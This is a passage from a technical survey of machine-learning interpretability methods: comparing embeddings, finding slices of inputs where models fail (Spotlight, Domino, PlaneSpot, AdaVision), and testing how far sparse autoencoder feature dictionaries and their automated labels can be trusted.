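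The distinction is easy to overlook when the data comes from the model under study. In another example, Wang and colleagues mapped 1.8 million prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion and 1.8 million of its pictures. The pictures had a dense cluster of artistic portraits that was missing from the prompts, so the imagined user suspected that the generator struggles with realistic faces. But the embeddings came from CLIP, a separate model, so the difference could also reflect how CLIP places pictures relative to texts.

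To see how a particular model arranges a dataset, someone has to run the data through that model and map its activations. The map depends on the layer they choose, and it doesn't show which differences between inputs affect the model's answers.

### Comparing two models' embeddings

Two models' maps are as hard to compare as two activation atlases, so Embedding Comparator compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two sets of embeddings. It normally lists 50 neighbours from each set and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, which is 0.25 if they have 20 neighbours in common. The calculation uses the original embeddings, so errors in the projection don't affect it, and the two models can have embeddings of different lengths. The tool sorts the items by similarity and shows those that differ most and least, each with its two lists of neighbours. It also draws both maps, by default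 with principal component analysis, a simpler projection that gives the same result every time.

One case used a network's own embeddings, so its results do describe that network. A researcher started with general-purpose word embeddings and trained the network further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Before training, the neighbours of "bore" included "carry" and "bears"; afterwards they included "dull" and "waste". The numbers 2 to 4 had moved towards negative words and 6 to 9 towards positive ones, presumably because reviewers give marks out of ten. The researcher found this without having to guess in advance that numbers would be worth checking.

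Boggust and colleagues interviewed 13 people who use embeddings, and several distrusted t-SNE. "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE," one said. Many also worried that their choice of words to compare was arbitrary.

The researchers then asked 15 people to compare embeddings trained on English books from 1800–1810 with others from 1990–2000. Each person spent half the session with Embedding Comparator and half with a programming notebook that had ready-made code for projections and neighbour lists. They reported their first finding after an average of 1 minute 16 seconds with Embedding Comparator and 8 minutes 13 seconds with the notebook. They also reported more findings with Embedding Comparator, an average of 10.7 compared with 4.1. Many noticed, for example, that "aids" had changed from a word for help to the name of a disease.

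These results support sorting items by how much they differ, though the study counted what participants found meaningful and did not test each finding separately. The largest vocabularies had only roughly 6,000 words, so the study provides little evidence about comparing millions of items. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points would probably also give some items different neighbours. Comparing such a pair first would show how low a similarity has to be before it suggests a real change.

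## Finding groups of inputs on which a model fails

The maps and groups described so far cover both right and wrong predictions. Someone who has to repair a model, or decide whether to use it, mostly wants to know where it goes wrong. An accuracy figure doesn't help much with this, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time may make its errors at random or mostly on one kind of input.

When the data is a table, a program can search its columns for slices, or groups of rows, on which the model makes many errors. *CASPER* (2026) describes an earlier tool, Slice Finder, that does this by training a decision tree or by working through combinations of column values. Images have no such columns. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs have learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so the models often miss patients who don't have one. A column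 search can't find this group if the hospital hasn't recorded which X-rays show a drain.

*Slice discovery* is the search for such groups when nobody has named them in advance. It starts from a trained model and a labelled dataset, and the groups it returns should meet two conditions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) states the first as

average loss in the slice > average loss over all inputs + ε

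where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and ε is the smallest gap that counts. The second condition is coherence, which means that the members share something a person can put into words. Researchers use data that the model did not train on, because a network often fits its training examples almost perfectly and makes too few errors there to study.

Unlike SpRAy, slice discovery uses the errors themselves to form the groups, so it needs correct labels but no explanations.

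### Spotlight

The simplest approach is to read the inputs with the highest loss. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) tried this on Amazon reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. Nearly all the reviews with the highest loss were mislabeled, such as a scathing review with a rating of four or five stars. These were real problems with the data, but they revealed little about the model.

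Spotlight looks instead for a region where the average loss is high. It uses the activations of the model's last hidden layer, where similar inputs tend to lie close together, and gives each input a weight:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the activation for input i, μ is the centre of the spotlight, and a larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without that minimum, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst error. The researchers set this minimum to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the inputs it has covered and starts again.

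The first spotlight on the review data contained many Spanish reviews. The model had learned sentiment only from English sentences, and it consistently classified the Spanish reviews as negative. For a network that guessed gender from photographs of faces, five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The algorithm found these groups without labels for age, race or pose.

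The results were less clear for a question-answering model and for chest X-rays, where the list of worst errors showed much the same patterns. d'Eon and colleagues reported these cases so readers would not think they had picked only successes.

### CLIP and Domino

Spotlight leaves the reader to work out what a group has in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP to suggest an answer. CLIP consists of a picture network and a text network, trained together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. Training moves the embedding of each picture closer to that of its own text and away from those of other texts.

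In the first of its three steps, Domino computes an embedding zᵢ for each input. It uses CLIP for photographs, but for X-rays and recordings of brain activity the researchers trained similar models on doctors' reports.

The second step sorts the inputs into groups with a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping distributions. It chooses the groups to maximize

sum over i of log( sum over j of πⱼ × N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ )

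where πⱼ is the share of all inputs in group j, and N is the height at zᵢ of a bell-shaped distribution with centre μⱼ and spread Σⱼ. The true label is yᵢ, the model's prediction is ŷᵢ, and P(yᵢ | j) and P(ŷᵢ | j) are how common that label and that prediction are in group j. The algorithm alternates between estimating how strongly each input belongs to each group and recalculating the groups from those estimates.

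The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with embeddings. At γ = 0 they don't count, and the method becomes ordinary clustering. Suppose a classifier that detects birds wrongly answers "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky. The photograph could belong to either of two equally large groups, A and B, and its embedding fits A four times as well as B. In both groups, 90% of the photographs have the true label "no bird", so the label does not favour either. The classifier answered "bird" for 30% of group A and 60% of group B.

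| γ | Weight of A compared with B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% in A |
| 1 | 4 × 0.3 to 0.6, or 2 to 1 | 67% in A |
| 10 | 4 × 0.3¹⁰ to 0.6¹⁰, or 1 to 256 | over 99% in B |

Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which weights errors heavily. They advise lowering γ if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those whose predictions differ most from their labels. Group B would rank above group A because the classifier predicted "bird" for 60% of the photographs in group B and 30% of those in group A, while only 10% of the photographs in each group contain a bird.

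In the third step, Domino chooses a phrase to describe each group. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, because a phrase that only named the class wouldn't help. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the phrase with the highest dot product. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

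### Testing on planted slices

Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses to check the results against, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted weaknesses in 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used brain recordings. They took datasets with known subgroups and changed the training data by making a subgroup rare, tying the correct answer to an irrelevant attribute, or mislabeling some of a subgroup's examples. They then trained a model and kept the setting if the model was clearly less accurate on the planted slice.

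Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the tests with photographs, the first phrase it produced was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the slices with an irrelevant attribute and 39% of the slices with wrong labels. These figures probably understate its ability somewhat, since a trained model may have other weaknesses, and finding those would not count as correct in the benchmark.

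When the planted fault involved an irrelevant attribute, a much simpler method often did better. It sorted the inputs by true label and predicted label, putting all the false alarms in one group and the misses in another. If a model mistakes empty skies for birds because its training photographs of birds usually showed sky, the group of false alarms will be mostly photographs of sky.

The benchmark also compared CLIP's embeddings with the activations of the model under study. For photographs, CLIP's embeddings gave considerably better groups overall, but the gap was much smaller when the model under study had learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, probably because such a model has to detect the attribute and so represents it in its activations. A separate embedding model is more useful for finding distinctions that the model under study has failed to learn.

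### Failures as directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, looked for a single direction in CLIP's embedding space along which a class gets harder, whereas Domino looks for clusters of errors. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The failure direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Because a flat boundary cannot bend around individual errors, it can pick up only a pattern that many of them share. If the classifier also predicts errors on held-out images, the failure is probably systematic.

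To describe the direction w, the method compares each detailed caption c with a general one r, such as "a photo of a person", and computes

score of caption = w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The captions with the most extreme scores describe the hardest and easiest images. In one test, a network learned to tell old faces from young ones using photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors.

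In another test, Jain and colleagues removed most of the training images of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, for example beavers from "aquatic mammals". The hardest caption named the underrepresented subclass for 16 of the 20 classes.

The method also found failures that nobody had planted. For the tench, the direction reflected whether a person was holding the fish, which fits what Summit's graph suggested about the same class. Among X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs, 38% were taken in a position that doctors use for patients too ill to stand, compared with 60% of the flagged images. The network may have treated the position as a sign of illness.

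The method finds one direction per class, so it captures only the most prominent failure in each. If a network has trouble with both black dogs and wet dogs, the method may describe one group and miss the other, or mix the two.

### PlaneSpot and a stricter benchmark

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) pointed out that benchmarks like Domino's cannot measure false discoveries, because a returned group that nobody planted could be either a mistake or a real weakness. To avoid this problem, they trained networks to detect whether a square was present in artificial pictures of simple shapes. They gave the wrong label to every training picture with a chosen combination of properties, such as a square together with a circle. The networks were almost always right outside the planted groups and almost always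 wrong inside them, so the researchers knew every weakness.

A returned group counted as correct if at least 80% of its inputs belonged to one planted group. A planted group counted as found if the correct groups together contained at least 80% of its inputs.

Their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the model's activations to two coordinates with a relative of t-SNE, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. The table compares it with Spotlight, Domino and Barlow (an earlier method based on decision trees).

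| Method | Planted groups found, artificial pictures | Returned groups that were false, artificial pictures | Planted groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The last column shows results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where the methods did much worse even though the researchers lowered both thresholds to 50%. All four also found a smaller share of the planted groups when a model had several, and often merged two into one. Earlier benchmarks had mostly planted one fault per model, which now looks too easy.

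PlaneSpot's success is a little surprising, given the advice not to compute clusters from a flat map. The confidence coordinate probably helps, and a projection may keep similar errors together even if it distorts large distances. But PlaneSpot's inventors also designed the benchmark, and Domino did better on photographs when the model had a single, broadly defined fault.

### What people concluded from the groups

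A slice is useful only if someone can look at it and correctly say where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning could do this. The model was a network that detected objects in COCO photographs, and it had no planted faults. The researchers ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and took 20 groups from each method. For comparison, they made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors.

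Each participant saw 12 groups, each showing 20 photographs, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the participant described the kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check.

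Of the 136 conclusions people drew, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but about a quarter of the conclusions people drew from it were wrong.

Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. For Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions.

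An earlier example from Plumb and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If the dataset has 200 such photographs, a slice discovery method could gather the 20 errors into one group. A viewer would see only misclassified photographs of zebras with people and reasonably conclude that the model can't handle them. The group is coherent and every error in it is real, but it omits the 180 correct predictions. Methods that search for high error tend to leave out correct predictions in this way.

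People also interpret the same group differently. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, while all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people test a description immediately, preferably by showing them examples that contradict it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for testing a description once someone has one. The user supplies a criterion in words, and SemSlicer tries to collect every example that meets it, including those the model got right.

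### Testing with a person and a language model

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, which combines searching for failures with checking them. The user begins with a topic, such as "stop sign". AdaVision uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from LAION-5B, a set of five billion web images, and runs the model being tested on them. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the embedding of the topic with the embeddings of pictures on which the model failed, so each round moves towards harder cases. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts likely failures first.

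When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests others based on the topics that have produced the most failures. The suggestions don't have to be reliable, because the user can ignore the bad ones.

In a study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that only searched by topic name. They had 15 to 20 minutes with each version. Twelve found two or more failure-prone topics with AdaVision, compared with one using the simpler version. Participants found that a strong ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen countertop, and that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

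Gao and colleagues then compared these topics with Domino's captions on new pictures. For ViT-H/14, the failure rate was 28.5% on AdaVision's topics and 7.3% or 8.6% on Domino's captions, depending on which version of Domino was used. Domino's rates exclude captions that were nonsensical or about the wrong object, which made up 33% and 62% of the captions in the two versions. One coherent caption described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but the model failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it.

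Domino looks much worse here than in the study by Johnson and colleagues. One difference is that people wrote the descriptions in that study, whereas here Domino's captions were generated automatically. ViT-H/14 is also a stronger classifier that makes few errors on ImageNet, so Domino had fewer errors to cluster. AdaVision doesn't depend on a fixed test set, but this also means its results don't show how often a failure would occur in ordinary use.

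The researchers used the failures to improve the model. They trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 pictures from 30 topics, and its accuracy on new pictures from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it to only 82.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods write the descriptions before forming the groups. *HiBug2* (2025) argues that clustering first often produces incoherent groups, and that labelling visual attributes first avoids this. *GH-ESD* (2025) forms hypotheses about where a model might fail and tests them statistically, much as Johnson and colleagues did by hand. It also provides an expert-annotated benchmark of real rather than planted failures by object detectors and a segmentation model.

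*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from them. This can separate failures where the model gets a concept wrong from failures where it recognizes every concept but has rarely seen that combination. The two kinds of failure call for different repairs. The method does require training an additional model.

Language models pose a further difficulty because their open-ended answers are often not simply right or wrong. Toxicity classification is one of the easier cases, since it has clear labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which errors an annotator should check for membership of a slice, such as comments about one demographic group. On several slices, the method reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available membership labels.

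For broader tasks, a language model can also write the description. *TIDE* (2026) prompts a language model with instructions that the model being studied handled badly and others it handled well, to identify which capabilities that model lacks. These answers need to be checked on new examples, just as the participants' descriptions in the human study do. *BehaviorBox* (2025) instead uses sparse autoencoders to find where two language models perform differently, and *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to find weak areas in models and gaps in benchmarks.

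*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items by whether the same models tend to pass or fail them, without looking at the items' content. With 2,664 tasks and 18 models, it predicted failures across models with a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Saban, who works at the evaluation company Patronus AI, also applied the method to 630 records of attacks on AI agents. The success rates reported by a language-model judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from what had actually been executed, so any groups built on those labels would be meaningless.

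Other researchers have automated the search for failures. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, trained one model to ask questions about images that another model would answer wrongly, so the search doesn't need a person, as AdaVision's does. *FailureAtlas* (2025) systematically tests image generators on combinations of objects and attributes, stopping at the simplest ones that fail. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, it tested 439,467 combinations and found 247,430 failing slices. A person who spent ten seconds on each failing slice would need about 690 hours to read the list.

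## Dictionaries of learned features and how far to trust them

Slice discovery needs correct labels and finds only the inputs that a model gets wrong. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only the model's activations, from which it learns a long list, or dictionary, of features. A language model can then write a short description of each feature. A reader can use the dictionary like the index of a book, looking up "legal contracts" to find the texts in which the matching feature was active. Since 2025, much of the research on these dictionaries has tested whether the entries are accurate and complete, and whether a second dictionary would contain the same ones.

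### Why single neurons make a poor index

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The simplest index would have one entry per neuron, meaning one for each position in that list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes how Bills and colleagues tried this in 2023. They had GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and then use each label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The researchers compared these predictions with the real responses. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

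A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, like the channel in InceptionV1 that responded to both animal faces and cars. A network has far more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each pattern with a combination of neurons. This is called *superposition*.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and its activation is (5, 0) for texts about law, (0, 5) for cooking and (3, 4) for football. The first neuron is active for law and football, and the second for cooking and football. Neither neuron has a simple label, even though the three topics have clearly different activations.

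### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the formulas:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The two W's are tables of learned numbers, and the two b's are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The function σ sets low values to zero. McDougall and colleagues use a version called JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

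Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with a strength above zero)

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, the offsets are zero, and every threshold is 4.5.

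| Text | Activation | Dot products | Strengths after the threshold | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 0 | (5, 0) |
| Cooking | (0, 5) | 0, 5, 4 | 0, 5, 0 | (0, 5) |
| Football | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) |

Each topic now has its own feature. The football text could also be rebuilt perfectly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but that would use two features and incur a penalty of 2λ instead of λ, so training favours a separate feature for football.

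In the same example, a text about both law and cooking might have the activation (5, 5), with dot products of 5, 5 and 7, so the football feature would wrongly become active too. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which leaves room for many directions that barely overlap. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Other designs limit the number of active features differently. TopK keeps only the K strongest features for each token, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens. The older ReLU design penalizes the sum of the strengths. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that this penalty also makes the strengths too small.

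### Writing and scoring the labels

Nobody could label a hundred thousand features by hand, so researchers use a language model. A feature *fires* on a token when its strength there is above zero. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and the SAE, and save passages on which the feature fires, especially those where it is strongest.
2. Show these passages to a language model, often with some on which the feature does not fire, and ask for a short label.
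3. Give a language model the label and a shuffled set of new passages, and ask which of them make the feature fire.
4. Compare its answers with the feature's real behaviour.

The score is the share of correct answers. If the language model is right about 12 of 14 passages, the label scores 0.86. When half of the passages make the feature fire, guessing scores about 0.5.

A label can be too broad and still do well on this test. If a feature fires only on football, the label "sport" will predict its behaviour well as long as the other passages are about politics or gardening. Passages about rugby would reveal the mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate correct predictions on new texts as only moderate evidence for a label. They also ask for tests on near misses and a check that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

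A feature with a good label may also have little effect on the model's output. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them twice, once by their label scores and once by how well strengthening a feature steered the model's answers. The correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.30.

### Browsing a dictionary

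Anthropic published two early studies with browsable dictionaries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) analysed a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, mainly through a dictionary of 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the latest version of its collection of dictionaries for its open Gemma models. It covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers in each model also have larger ones with up to a million. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had by then given lower priority to basic research on SAEs.

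At ten seconds per label, reading even a dictionary of 16,000 features would take about 45 hours, and reading one with a million would take nearly 2,800. Such dictionaries are too long to skim, so readers depend on search. On Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-27b* page, for instance, a reader can choose a layer, search the labels, or open a feature at random.

The page for a feature typically shows its label, how often it fires, and the passages where it fires most strongly, with the tokens it fires on highlighted. It may also list the next words that the feature makes more or less likely. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple record of this kind for a feature from the language model Pythia-6.9b, whose label is about economic concepts, development and business. The feature's three strongest passages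 name an Economic Development Transportation Fund, an Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation, and it fired on "Development" in each. The feature may therefore be much narrower than its label, and a reader would have to look at the examples to see this.

### Texts on which a feature fails to fire

The passages on a feature's page show where it fired, but not which similar passages it missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss such passages. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. If the originals were about watermelons, the new passages would be too. They did not show the model the feature's label, so a bad label could not affect the result. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages on which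 it fires.

The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of a million for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller and older Gemma model. Only 2,061 were suitable for the test. The rest fired too rarely, or often stopped firing when they shortened the example passages.

Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 (2%) that fired on no more than a fifth. A reader could not identify these features from their label scores. If a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 were the only one for its topic, a search using it would find about 200 of 1,000 relevant texts.

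The new passages might have been poor imitations, so the researchers ran a blind test in which people compared passages with a feature's real examples. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, versus 83% of passages that had activated it.

One known cause is *absorption*. When a dictionary contains both a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra, the general feature may stop firing on algebra, because training penalizes using two features more than using one. A reader who looked up "mathematics" would then miss the texts about algebra. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't represented the topic.

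### Agreement with human annotations

Another way to check an index is to compare it with one made by people. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They used a collection of bird photographs annotated with details such as the colour and pattern of the belly, and COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with everyday objects.

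For each annotated property, they looked for the feature that fired on the same photographs. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of photographs with the property among those on which the feature fires. Recall is the share of all photographs with the property on which it fires. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and one feature fires on 40 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, so its F1 score is 0.57. If a second feature fires on another 40 of them and on nothing else, the two features together have an F1 score of 0.89.

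Klotz and colleagues therefore also matched each property to a group of up to three features. They chose the best feature, set aside the photographs it covered, and repeated this on the remaining photographs until another feature no longer helped. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did, which suggests that dictionaries often split a human concept across several features. Even the groups fell well short of classifiers trained directly on the annotations, so the features recovered only part of the information in the models.

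Features could also match an annotation by accident, for example by responding to the background. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one property, such as a plain breast changed to a spotted one. They then computed

score = (average change for the added property) − (average change for the removed property)

A change counts as 1 if a property's features turn on, −1 if they turn off and 0 otherwise. If the features for "spotted" turn on in 60% of the pairs and those for "plain" turn off in 30%, the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

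TopK dictionaries trained on the birds matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their score on paired pictures peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches were apparently coincidences. The researchers recommend moderate sizes, but their largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, and the best size for a language model may be quite different from the best size for these image models. A feature that matches no annotation may still be real, since a model can learn patterns that nobody thought to annotate.

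### Whether a second dictionary has the same entries

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, set by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The same problem appeared in three language models and on two datasets. ReLU dictionaries varied less across seeds than dictionaries of the newer TopK design.

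The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For each comparison, they paired the two dictionaries' features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature has a *counterpart* if both pairings match it to the same feature. It is *shared* if both similarities are also above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

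The results below are for Gemma 2 2B.

| Design | Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Finding a counterpart for a feature is, by itself, weak evidence that the two represent the same thing. In one pair with middling similarity, one feature was labeled as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other as being about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features fired on comparatives such as those followed by "than".

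The usual quality measures would not have revealed these differences. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, and label scores were sometimes higher with less data.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They compared dictionaries across many seeds, models and sizes, and found that recurring features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

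The unstable features also tended to lie in the same regions of activation space from one run to the next. Two SAEs may divide the same region along different directions, much as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. On this view, the region is reproducible even when the individual features change between runs.

A feature found in several dictionaries is therefore much better evidence than a feature found in only one. Gemma Scope 2 includes some extra dictionaries trained with other seeds, so readers can compare dictionaries without training a new one. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct features from different runs into more stable dictionaries, with no loss in how accurately they reconstructed the activations.

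### How the size of the dictionary changes its entries

Researchers have to choose the number of features before training a dictionary. In the earlier example, a dictionary with only two features could rebuild the football text from law and cooking, but it would have no entry for football. A much larger one might have separate entries for match reports and transfer news. If there were one correct list of basic features, larger dictionaries should come closer to it.

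*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports two tests of this idea. One inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features could replace similar ones already there, but others improved the result when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

In the other test, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Features from large dictionaries were often combinations of features from smaller ones. For example, a feature for one famous physicist might break down into parts for science, fame and a nationality. The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the entries in the large ones were not basic units.

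Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity across seven SAE designs. The finer entries in a larger dictionary may therefore miss more of the relevant texts.

Supporters of SAEs can accept these results without giving up the method. Leask suggests choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. But this view rules out some common conclusions. For instance, the number of features about a topic is a poor measure of how much the model has learned about it, because that number depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

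### Label scores on untrained networks

If a dictionary lists what a model has learned, a network that has learned nothing should produce a much worse one. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers in several ways. One version kept the trained token embeddings, and another randomized those too. As a control, they gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared.

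They trained SAEs on each version, mostly with 100 million tokens and 64 times as many features as numbers in the activation. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 random features per dictionary. The scoring task was a variant called *fuzzing*, in which the language model is given passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on the marked tokens.

The trained and randomized networks scored similarly in many settings, particularly for the largest models, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations also distinguished poorly between trained and randomized networks.

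The features in the randomized networks were mostly simple. One fired on the word "small", another on "tasks", and another on "Stark", whether it appeared in the name of a university town, a company or the character Tony Stark. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word that is easy to label but reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

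To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's firing was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are each token's share of the feature's total strength. A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers detect more abstract patterns. In the randomized networks it stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained networks had features that both fired on many different tokens and had accurate labels.

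Heap and colleagues therefore object to treating the average label score as evidence that an SAE has succeeded, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing the model learned. They also cite earlier results in which the control did distinguish trained from random networks. Label scores separated the two in the one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, and SAEs found far more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. Language may be an unusually easy case for a random network because single words already carry so much meaning.

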